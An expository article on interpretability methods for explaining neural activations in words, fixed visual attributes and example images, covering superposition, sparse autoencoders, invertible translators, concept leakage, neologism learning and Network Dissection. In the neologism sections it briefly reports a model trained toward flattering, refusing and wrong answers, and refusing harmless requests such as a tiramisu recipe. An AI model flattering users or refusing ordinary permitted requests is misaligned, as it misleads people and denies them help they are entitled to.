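# Explaining Neural Activations in Words, Visual Attributes and Example Images

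## What it means to explain an activation in human terms

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The designers decide what the numbers in the final layer stand for, such as the scores for "dog" and "bicycle", but they don't decide this for the layers in between. Interpretability research tries to work out what those intermediate numbers stand for after the network has been trained. For networks that process images, the explanation usually takes one of three forms: a description in words, a label from a prepared list of visual properties, or a set of example images. These forms differ in what they can express and in what a reader can do with them.

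### Activations, units and features

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one internal layer for one input, though the word can also mean the value of a single neuron. If the layer has *d* neurons, each input gives a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. A unit is a single neuron or channel. Channels belong to convolutional networks, the image models on which researchers did much of the early work by manual inspection. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every position of the picture, so each channel yields a map of values that are high wherever the picture matches the filter.

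An obvious way to explain a network's activations is to describe what each unit responds to, and this works for some units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that detects table lamps, in a network trained to classify places. But *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

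A layer usually has far fewer channels than a complicated scene has concepts, so the network has to represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels, and such combinations should be common. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made this argument in *Net2Vec* and tested it, mainly on AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each of more than a thousand labelled concepts, they trained a weighting of all the channels in a layer to recognise the concept, and compared it with a single channel. The combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy at deciding whether a concept was present levelled off at around 15 channels for scene types and at up to 50 for most other categories. Many channels also helped with several concepts. This arrangement, with each concept spread over many units and each unit shared by many concepts,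 is called a distributed code.

When a neuron responds to more than one property, part of the reason can be just the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two neurons that each carry one property of the input. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties, but the two directions stay at right angles, and rotating back recovers everything.

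In crowding, or superposition, a layer holds more properties than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. In the smallest case Shi and colleagues work through, a single neuron represents two on-off properties, f₁ and f₂, with the value h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value is read as f₁ being on and a negative value as f₂ being on. This reading fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on independently with probability *p*, the reading recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. At *p* = 0.01 that share is about 0.99. Sharing a neuron therefore loses little information as long as the properties seldom occur together, but anyone who inspects that neuron alone will find that it responds to two unrelated things.

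In both situations it is better to explain a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. A direction treated as one item of meaning is called a feature, and its value for a given input is roughly how far the activation extends along it. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. This picture is a working assumption. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect cases where a concept seems to occupy a curved or many-dimensional shape instead of a line. They also want a feature to influence the model's behaviour as well as track a concept.

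In at least one network, single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, though they may not be the only directions worth interpreting. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one AlexNet layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 percent. A network whose next layer reversed the rotation would still classify exactly as before.

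To find features that nobody has named in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation *h* into a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry by the dictionary direction that belongs to it and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

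‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 directions on the image-processing parts of two current models.

An SAE's output is still numbers. Item 4,071 of its dictionary, for example, has a direction, and a value for each image, but no name, and it may not correspond to anything a person could name. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual technical scores for SAEs on images, such as reconstruction quality and sparsity, with a score for how well a written explanation predicts a feature's values. The technical scores did not correlate with the explanation score or with one another. An SAE can supply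 better candidates for explanation, but someone still has to choose the terms in which to explain them.

### Interpretation as translation

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) defines an interpretation as a translation between two domains that lets a person understand concepts of the first in terms of concepts of the second. Here the first domain is the activations of the network being explained. The second is something people already understand, and the paper's examples are textual descriptions, visual attributes and images. The paper also builds a network that translates in both directions without loss, but its definition fits much less exact methods too.

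Explaining an activation in human terms is like translating it. A translation can fail because the translator misread the original or because the target language has no word for it. A bad explanation of a unit may therefore result from the unit, the method or the vocabulary.

People can convey a concept with words or examples. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses the example of "red", which one can convey by using the word or pointing to something red. Either works because people agree on which things the word describes. They have no such agreement about a network's internal numbers, so researchers have to link those numbers to concepts by experiment. They usually do this with a probe dataset, a collection of inputs that they run through the model while recording its activations.

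To describe a unit or feature in text, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what those inputs have in common. To assign it a visual attribute, they run images with human labels through the network and pick the label whose marked regions overlap most with the regions where the unit is active. To explain it with example images, they show the images from the probe dataset that activate it most strongly.

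*Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013) defines an attribute as a visually measurable property of an object that carries a meaning, such as the shape of a hat or the colour of a ball. Attributes are a distinct vocabulary because they come from a fixed list. Cimpoi's group started with 98 English words for textures. They dropped words such as "corrugated", which they judged to be about the shape of a surface, and "messy", which need not correspond to anything visual. They also merged near-synonyms such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed", which left 47 words. The pruning made it feasible to label thousands of images consistently, but it also removed distinctions that a network might make. Bau and colleagues later used the same 47 words for textures in their own labelled collection, which also includes names of objects, parts, scenes, materials and eleven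 colours.

An example image can also be generated, rather than found in a dataset, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting synthetic image is also called a feature visualisation.

All three vocabularies have counterparts for language models. Free text works as it does for images, and in some newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, a language model writes the text directly from the activation. Instead of visual attributes, explanations can use labels from a fixed set, such as parts of speech, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) that an activation would make more likely as the model's next output. Passages that strongly activate a feature replace example images. According to Barez and colleagues, automated systems currently gather such passages to infer a name for the feature, so the text is often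 based on the examples.

### One invented unit, explained three ways

Suppose that a unit in an image model activates on thin dark vertical bars against a pale background. Fences, barcodes and radiators all activate it. Because this unit is invented, we know the right answer and can compare explanations with it, which is never possible for a real unit.

The best match from the list of 47 textures is probably "striped", but that label is too broad. Zebras and sailors' shirts with horizontal bands are also striped, and neither should activate this unit much. Combining labels helps a little. "Striped" and "black" together exclude a red-and-white awning but not a zebra, and none of the 47 words means "vertical". The way people made the labels adds another problem. In the collection of Bau and colleagues, people labelled textures for whole images but outlined most objects. A fence at the edge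 of a street scene would then count as "fence" and not as "striped", and the unit could end up with an object's name. Something similar happened with a real unit in their study, which the method labelled "crosswalk" and a human annotator described as "horizontal lines".

A sentence can be more specific, such as "thin, dark, vertical bars on a light background". It can describe orientation, thickness and contrast without relying on a predefined list. But whoever writes the sentence sees only the images with the strongest activations. If most of these happen to show garden fences, the description may be "wooden fence in front of a house", which is just as specific but wrong.

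Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of mistake contextual bias. In one example, a model that saw the top images for a feature described it as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". They then gave the same model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its internal activations, and asked what was there. The model described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The first description included a bird only because many of the top images had one. They also examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in one of their scores. For the Gemma 3 model, the top-image method had mistaken a background for an animal in 23 of them, even with the inactive parts of each image covered. When a heatmap marked the active regions and left the rest visible, the count was 125. Those 300 features were chosen because the methods disagreed on them, so the rate among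 all features is presumably lower.

Even a wrong explanation in words has the merit of being testable. "Wooden fence" implies that a barcode won't activate the unit, so a single barcode that does is enough to refute it.

Example images can show what activates a unit without anyone having to describe it in words. Suppose a reader gets nine photographs of four fences, three radiators and two barcodes. The reader sees at once that they have something in common, but can't tell which shared property matters. The bars are all vertical, thin, dark, evenly spaced and sharp-edged, and the objects are all man-made. The pictures don't settle whether the unit would also respond to a single lamp post, a row of birches in the snow, or white bars on black. Real units present the same ambiguity. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog and a tennis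 ball, so the channel could be responding to either or both. Olah and colleagues put the question "Baseball—or stripes?" under the pictures for one of their units.

A synthetic image can narrow this down. For the invented unit, it would probably show upright dark lines without a fence, which would rule out "man-made" as an explanation. But one optimised image may show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they made the procedure produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit also included one of a spoon.

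### Coverage, usability and fit

The bar unit raises three questions that one can ask of any explanation. The first is whether the vocabulary has any item, or combination of items, for what the activation encodes. "Striped" fell short here because the list had nothing for orientation. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept outside their labelled data will score badly, however clear it is to a person. In one layer of VGG, another image classifier, 193 of 512 channels matched no labelled concept, according to *Learned Features*. That figure alone doesn't show whether the list lacked the right words or those channels had no single meaning. Free text covers much more, since words combine without limit, but it may not cover everything. Barez and colleagues allow that networks use concepts for which people have no words. Pictures could show an instance of such a concept if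 the probe dataset contains one, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

An explanation is usable if a person can do something correctly with it, such as pick which of two new photographs will activate the unit more. Someone told only "striped" has no reason to choose a radiator over a zebra, but someone who has seen the nine photographs might well choose the radiator without being able to say why.

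An explanation fits if the model represents and uses the named thing as the explanation says. Showing that the model uses it is harder than showing that the model represents it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which range from the presence of information in an activation, through the effects of changing a feature, to an account that correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. They point out that words can describe a feature well even if the network does not use it. For example, the sentence about thin dark bars might predict every value of the invented unit even if later layers ignored the unit.

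Theory, comparison with labelled data and attempts to rebuild activations from their explanations relate mainly to coverage. Experiments with people and reports from practice are relevant to usability. Predicting activations tests the first half of fit, and testing the second half requires interventions inside the model.

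## Theories of translating between machine and human concepts

Esser and colleagues built a two-way translator that turns an activation into a new list of numbers and turns that list back into the same activation. Known groups of numbers in the list should stand for known concepts. Since the translation loses nothing, any failure must lie in what the groups contain and what people call them.

### An invertible translator

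The method splits the network under study at one hidden layer without changing the network. The layers up to the split, E, turn an image x into an activation z = E(x), a list of N numbers. (Here z is the activation, not the code inside a sparse autoencoder.) The remaining layers, G, turn z into the output. A second network, T, learns to map z to a new list u = T(z), which also has N numbers and is divided into groups u₀, u₁, …, u_K, called factors. Each factor should hold one concept, such as the colour of a digit.

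T has to be invertible, so that one can calculate z exactly from u. Ordinary neural networks usually lack this property, and Esser and colleagues therefore built T from special layers. One kind splits its input into halves h₁ and h₂ and computes

h₁′ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

h₂′ = h₂ · s₂(h₁′) + t₂(h₁′),

where s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are small ordinary networks. Anyone who has h₁′ and h₂′ can work out s₂(h₁′) and t₂(h₁′), solve the second line for h₂, and then solve the first line for h₁. This works as long as the multipliers are not zero, and nobody has to invert the small networks. A stack of such layers can bend the activation space in complicated ways and still be reversible.

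The inverse makes editing possible. A researcher computes u, changes one factor, maps the result back with T⁻¹ and passes it through G. An autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, then outputs an edited image, while a classifier outputs new class scores.

Esser and colleagues want to change one factor without disturbing the rest, so they train T to make the factors statistically independent. Each should follow a standard normal distribution:

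p(u) = N(u₀ | 0, I) · N(u₁ | 0, I) · … · N(u_K | 0, I).

With such a simple distribution, one can also draw random values for a factor, or move gradually between two values, and still get plausible activations.

Independence doesn't determine what any factor is about. That comes from pairs of images that share a concept, for example two photographs of the same species of animal. For a pair (a, b) that shares concept F, the model assumes

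u_F(b) ~ N(σ · u_F(a), (1 − σ²) I), and u_k(b) ~ N(0, I) for every other factor k.

The shared factor should therefore have correlation σ between the two images, and the other factors should be uncorrelated. Esser and colleagues set σ to 0.9 instead of 1 to allow for some bad pairs. If factor F were a single number with the value 2 in the first image, its value in the second should be near 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The second image's other factors should vary randomly around zero, regardless of their values in the first.

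Nobody can supply pairs for every concept in an activation z, but the factors must still contain all of its information so that z can be recovered from them. The residual factor u₀ holds whatever the named concepts don't cover.

For one pair, the loss that training minimises is

Σ_k ‖u_k(a)‖² + Σ_{k≠F} ‖u_k(b)‖² + ‖u_F(b) − σ u_F(a)‖² / (1 − σ²) − log|det T′(z_a)| − log|det T′(z_b)|.

The squared terms come from the normal distributions. With σ = 0.9, a mismatch in the shared factor adds about five times as much to the loss as an equally large value elsewhere. The squared terms alone would be smallest if T shrank every activation to zero. The two determinant terms prevent this because they measure how much T stretches or compresses the space around each activation, and compression raises the loss.

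A user without labelled pairs can define a concept with two sketches, such as one with mostly round curves and one with mostly angular ones for roundness. A style-transfer program, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, then makes a round and an angular version of every training image. The original and its two versions form three pairs that differ in roundness and little else. For these pairs the assumption is reversed, so every factor except F should correlate. This method takes very little work, but the resulting factor represents whatever the program changed, which may not be quite what the user meant by roundness.

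### How large each factor should be

Each factor needs a size before training can start. Esser and colleagues run the pairs for a concept through the network and calculate, for each of the N components of the activation, the correlation between the two images. If images that share a concept have similar activations, the layer presumably encodes that concept. The correlations add up to a score s_F, and the factor gets

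N_F = ⌊N · exp(s_F) / Σ_k exp(s_k)⌋

dimensions, with the highest possible score, N, going to the residual.

They tried this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours, using two networks whose activations have 64 dimensions. For an autoencoder, the method assigned 19 dimensions to colour and 12 to the digit. For a classifier that only had to identify the digit, it assigned 11 to colour and 22 to the digit. The remaining 33 and 31 dimensions went to the residual. The difference is in the expected direction, since the autoencoder has to reproduce the colour and the classifier doesn't need it.

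These sizes are easy to overinterpret, however. Under the printed formula, the autoencoder's sizes would require average correlations of about 0.98 for pairs that share a digit and 0.99 for pairs that share a colour. These can't both be true, because the colours are independent of the digits and the two correlations can therefore add up to at most 1. Averaging the correlations instead of summing them gives believable values of roughly 0.5 for colour and near 0 for the digit in the autoencoder, and near 0 for colour and about 0.7 for the digit in the classifier. If the researchers averaged them, a concept that a layer ignores still gets 11 or 12 of the 64 dimensions, so the classifier's 11 dimensions for colour would not show that it encodes colour. The autoencoder gets only 12 for the digit but can still redraw digits, so it doesn't ignore them. Its low correlation may just mean that two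 handwritten sevens in different colours have quite different codes.

The editing experiments are better evidence. Esser and colleagues let one factor of the digit classifier drift at random, mapped each step back into the network and recorded its predictions. The predicted digit changed when the digit factor drifted, but hardly changed when the colour factor did. They did the same with a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on animal faces. Its predictions often changed with roundness but not with greyness.

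One experiment used an autoencoder for animal faces to combine the species factor of one photograph with the residual of another. The resulting image showed the species from the first photograph looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. Gaze direction is an ordinary concept, and it was in the residual only because nobody had supplied pairs for it. A large residual therefore doesn't show that a network has concepts beyond human vocabulary. The residual mixes concepts that people could name with any that they could not, and the method cannot tell them apart.

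### What invertibility does not guarantee

If T is invertible, T⁻¹(T(z)) equals z, so translating an activation and then translating it back leaves the original network's performance unchanged. But a random rotation is also invertible, and it doesn't make activations any easier to understand.

Esser and colleagues also trained T without pairs, so users had to interpret the independent factors afterwards. In that version, rotating the whole list u gives factors that are just as independent and normally distributed, with the same training loss. Training therefore doesn't identify the directions that match human concepts. Pairs determine which factor represents which concept, but the dimensions within a factor can still be rotated without changing the loss. For example, there is no reason to expect one of the 19 colour dimensions to be hue and another brightness.

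An experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shows how the name given to a direction can be incomplete. Using the version of T trained without pairs, Esser and colleagues took the average difference between faces with and without a beard and moved other faces along this direction. In three of the four examples they print, the gender of the face changed as well. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs, and a plot in their supplement shows a lack of training examples of women with beards. The direction did control beards, but "beard" was an incomplete name for it because it also carried gender.

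Labelled pairs would not have fully solved this problem. Suppose one factor determined whether a face had a beard and another determined its gender. If the factors were independent, beards would be equally common among men and women in the data, which they aren't. Therefore, no translator can find factors for these photographs that match both concepts and are also independent.

T also cannot translate what earlier layers have discarded. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) show these discarded properties as images. They train an autoencoder that keeps nearly everything in an image, then a second, invertible network that separates the autoencoder's code into the activation under study and a remainder v, which holds what the activation lacks. Keeping the activation fixed while drawing many random values of v gives a set of different images that should all produce similar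 activations at that layer. The activation contains the properties these images share and lacks those that vary.

In the example images for FaceNet, a face recognition network, head pose varied increasingly in deeper layers, as one would hope, but whether the person wore glasses did not change in any layer. When Rombach and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time, FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. They conclude that the network may fail to recognise someone who has put on glasses. The example images suggested a hypothesis that researchers could then state in a short phrase and test with an edit. However, the images depend on the autoencoder, so they will not show a property it cannot generate.

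### When a factor deserves its name

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives conditions under which a person can safely apply a concept's name to part of a network. It calls a representation that meets these conditions "aligned", a term unrelated here to whether an AI system shares human goals. The idea goes back to *GlanceNets* (2022), which treats interpretability as a match between the model's representation and the user's.

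In one thought experiment, a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, such as the shape, size and colour of an object in a picture. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the numbers inside the machine. If turning the "size" knob changes only one number, the person can call that number "size".

In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, alignment has two conditions. Each named number M_j must depend on only one human concept, apart from random noise, and on average it must either always rise or always fall as that concept increases. Marconato and colleagues show that the first condition, called disentanglement, isn't enough. A number could depend on size alone and still rise and fall unpredictably as an object grows, so a person who saw it rise could not tell whether the object had become larger or smaller.

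Some concepts need several numbers. A machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left, right, up and down. Marconato and colleagues allow this kind of mixing within a block of related concepts, as long as the person can follow how the block changes. They would not allow a block that mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. How much mixing someone can follow depends on the person, so they leave this part of the definition to user studies. They also point out that vocabularies differ, so "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

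The autoencoder's 19 colour dimensions could at best be aligned as a block. Training on pairs pushes T towards factors that each depend on one concept, but the loss does not require the relation between the concept and the numbers to be simple enough for a person to follow.

Concept leakage occurs when numbers that should encode only the named concepts also carry information about something else. Marconato and colleagues measure it by choosing a label y that depends only on properties outside the named concepts, and asking how much the named concepts help to predict it:

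Λ = max_q E[log q(y | named concepts)] − max_r E[log r(y)].

The first term is the score of the best predictor given the named concepts, and the second is the score of the best predictor without any input. If the concepts are clean, the difference is zero. The difference cannot exceed the information that the omitted properties carry about y.

In their main example, a network learns to predict the shape and size of a small white figure from images that are all labelled with both. The figure is always in the centre during training. Later images place it near the top right or bottom left corner, and a second model must predict which corner is closer, using only the first network's outputs for shape and size. If it beats chance, information about position has leaked into those outputs. Marconato and colleagues report that this leakage occurs in practice, even with labels for every named concept.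 Checking the labels doesn't reveal it, because the "shape" output can be correct on every image and still contain information about position. A reader who learns that a decision depended on "shape" may then be badly misled.

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned representations cannot leak. The beard direction does not meet their standard for alignment. Showing that a representation does meet it is harder, because the test requires changing one concept while keeping the others fixed. This is easy with computer-drawn figures but often impossible with photographs. If a collection has no photographs of bearded women, for example, nobody can use it to test how adding a beard to a woman changes the representation.

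### The case for new words

Alignment theory compares parts of a machine with concepts that a person already has, so it offers no name for a part that matches none of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to coin new words, or neologisms, for such machine concepts.

Hewitt and his co-authors assume that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, a premise they support with examples but do not try to prove. One example is the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have rested on a pattern that no human player had noticed. They expect even concepts that look familiar to differ in detail. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and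 his co-authors think a new name would remind people that what the neuron tracks is probably not the same as the human concept of sentiment.

They also argue that having a word for a concept is convenient. People without a word for "house" could describe one each time, but they would find it hard to build further ideas such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". A successful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is not general enough, and a word like "thing" is not specific enough.

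One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. Their reply is that models with superhuman abilities will have concepts that people lack, which should widen the gap. Another objection is that existing words are enough, since people can combine them into longer descriptions. In reply, they concede that natural language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at inconvenient length. This makes their conclusion weaker than their title, because it claims only that existing words are clumsy. Hewitt's later summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, returns to the stronger claim that present human languages are inadequate.

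### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt and colleagues also tested the idea by adding one new token to a language model and training only its embedding, the list of numbers into which the model first converts a token. They trained it so that prompts containing the new word would lead to a preferred kind of response. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

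Their first new word was about answer length. They prompted Gemma, a Google model, to "ensure" that an answer had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions had the requested length. When they replaced "ensure" with the new word, many more did. But the request was already easy to express in English. Gemma understood it poorly or could not act on it, and training fixed that.

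The new word for diversity was used to request an answer unlike the previous ones. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number even after 100 tries. With the word, its guesses were much more varied. Again, people already have a word for this concept.

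Only one of the three experiments tested translation from machine concepts to human ones. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, the model wrote effusively and rated those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for the opposite, it gave answers that averaged 3.2 and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as one for a tiramisu recipe. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from the experiment, but they reported it in ordinary English.

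*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new words more directly. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer, showing a small version of Gemma 3 examples of the answers but no definitions, and then asked it what each word meant. A larger model condensed its replies to a dozen questions into one long description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the prompt with this description and, separately, with single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closed.

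| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single synonyms did badly, which supports the view that one existing word is often not enough. The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, and most of the difference comes from one row, the habit of using the word "like" very often. Gemma failed to describe this habit, though a few words of English are enough to describe it. Without that row, the averages are 90 percent for the new words and 92 percent for the descriptions.

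The suggested synonyms may also reveal less about the model's concepts than they seem to, because some seem to come from the words' initial embedding. The researchers initialized the words for the "like" habit, flattery, refusal and wrong answers with the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" for the "like" habit, and "unmatched" and "unique" for flattery.

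In an early trial with a new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma listed a more striking synonym, "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened responses from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. The result is good evidence that models and people can use the same word differently, but weaker evidence that people need new words, because an existing word already had the effect and people only had to find out how the models interpret it.

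Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions on a different model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction 94.8 percent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction 85.7 percent. The instructions had an advantage because Park and colleagues had also used them to produce the training examples. Hewitt's group also started from English instructions for most of its concepts. Such experiments can show that a new word is an efficient way to control a model, but they are unlikely to reveal a concept that English cannot describe.

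In these experiments, training changed how the model reads the new word but did not teach the model to write it. A later variant, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), trains the numbers that govern both, and has the model answer questions about the trait. This is closer to a vocabulary that both people and the model can use. *Skill Neologisms* extends the approach to skills, which may be a better test of the limits of description, since a listener can be told how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one.

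### Do different concepts require new words?

Even if machines have concepts that humans have no names for, combinations of human words may still describe them. English has no single word for what activates the invented bar unit, for example, but a short phrase describes it well enough.

If no word in a fixed vocabulary distinguishes two cases, no combination of those words can describe a concept that applies to only one of them. The list of 47 textures, for example, cannot distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind observer who cannot tell certain wavelengths apart. To show that a language cannot express a machine concept, one would have to find such a pair of cases, not just observe that the concept is unfamiliar.

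The strict claim is hard to sustain for English as a whole, because English includes numbers and one could read an activation aloud digit by digit. That reading would leave nothing out, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the activation. The length of the shortest useful description matters more, and the argument from convenience is stronger there.

Most possible concepts have no short description, because there are far more concepts than short texts. Ten yes-or-no properties distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. If a concept can be any selection of these kinds, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, all definable by combining the ten properties. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, most of these concepts would need a description of about 77 words or more. With twenty properties, the figure is about 79,000 words, the length of a novel. However, the concepts a network learns aren't random, and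 a concept that is useful for prediction probably has some regularity that shortens its description. Experiments are needed to find out how much shorter, such as those that measure how much of a visual neuron's behaviour a text description captures.

A failed search for a description also proves little. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first explanation relied on representation theory, a branch of algebra. A second team found it incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, which are subsets of a group. A third team then found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. The algebra in the first two explanations was much older than the networks, but researchers had been missing the right combination of existing ideas.

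A new word is also less useful to a person than to a model. Training can adjust the word's embedding until it has the desired effect on the model, but a person needs a definition or a set of examples to learn what the word means. Examples can teach a concept without relying on existing words, as definitions must. Chess grandmasters, for instance, learned a program's concepts from positions on the board. Once a person has learned a concept, a new word is still useful for referring to it without explaining it again.

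The strongest candidate so far for a concept that needs a new word is what Hewitt and colleagues call "likely". An answer is likely in this sense if a stronger model, Gemini, gives it a higher probability than it gives a reference answer. The definition is clear, but a weaker model or a person can't tell from it how to write such an answer. Gemma succeeded 67 percent of the time when the prompt used a new word for the concept, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers did not try a long description of what makes an answer likely, so it remains unknown whether existing words would have worked as well.

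## Tests against fixed lists of attributes

A fixed list of words makes it easier to test whether existing words are enough, because a program can compare every word on the list with every unit of a network. Bau and colleagues introduced this kind of test with Network Dissection, and most later ones build on it.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images labeled with the location of each concept. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Merging removed some detail from the labels. For example, one of the collections has a label for a cat's left front leg, but Broden keeps only "cat" and "leg". A unit that responded only to left legs could therefore get no label more exact than "leg".

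To label a unit, a program runs all the images through the network and records how active the unit is at each position. It then finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. Because the unit's map is coarser than the image, the program enlarges it to full size and marks the region M where the activation is above the threshold. For each concept, it compares M with the region L that carries the concept's label, adding up pixels over the whole collection:

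IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

This score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a collection has a million pixels, so the invented bar unit is above its threshold at 5,000 of them. Three of the concepts might then score as follows.

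| Concept | Pixels with the label | Shared with the unit | In at least one region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 12,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 0.13 |
| Radiator | 1,500 | 900 | 5,600 | 0.16 |
| Striped | 60,000 | 3,000 | 62,000 | 0.05 |

The unit becomes a "radiator" unit, although fences make up more than twice as much of its active region. "Striped" accounts for most of that region but comes last, because it also covers a lot of other pixels. Large concepts are at a disadvantage in general. If a concept covers more than 12.5 percent of all pixels, its score can't exceed 0.04 even if every active pixel lies inside it. (The real method leaves out images without any label of the same category, which this example ignores.)

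The labels do seem to reflect something about the networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, applied it to a network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs. Almost none of the network's units were labelled with a colour, as expected for a network that never receives colour as input.

Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. They used an AlexNet trained to classify places, for which earlier raters had written a short phrase about each unit. For each unit, new raters saw a phrase and 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted, and decided whether the phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from the program. The comparison covers only units for which raters had accepted a human phrase.

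| Layer | Units with an accepted human phrase | Raters approve the human phrase | Raters approve the program's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program came closest to people in the last layer, where many units respond to whole objects. It did worst in the first layer, which Bau and colleagues attribute to the list, because its colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. Textures remained a problem even in the last layer. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, raters approved 39 percent of the program's labels for texture units, compared with 96 percent of the human phrases for the same units. People could describe these units well, so the problem was in the list or in how the program chose from it. However, raters saw only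 the images that activated each unit most strongly, so their approval doesn't show that a label fits the unit's response to other images.

### Longer formulas, weaker activations and new words

If a unit responds to both fences and radiators, a combination of labels can describe it better than a single label. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and AND NOT. For the invented unit, "fence OR radiator" shares 2,900 pixels with the active region and scores 0.19, higher than either label alone. A thousand concepts can form billions of three-term formulas, so their method builds formulas one term at a time and extends only the best few at each step.

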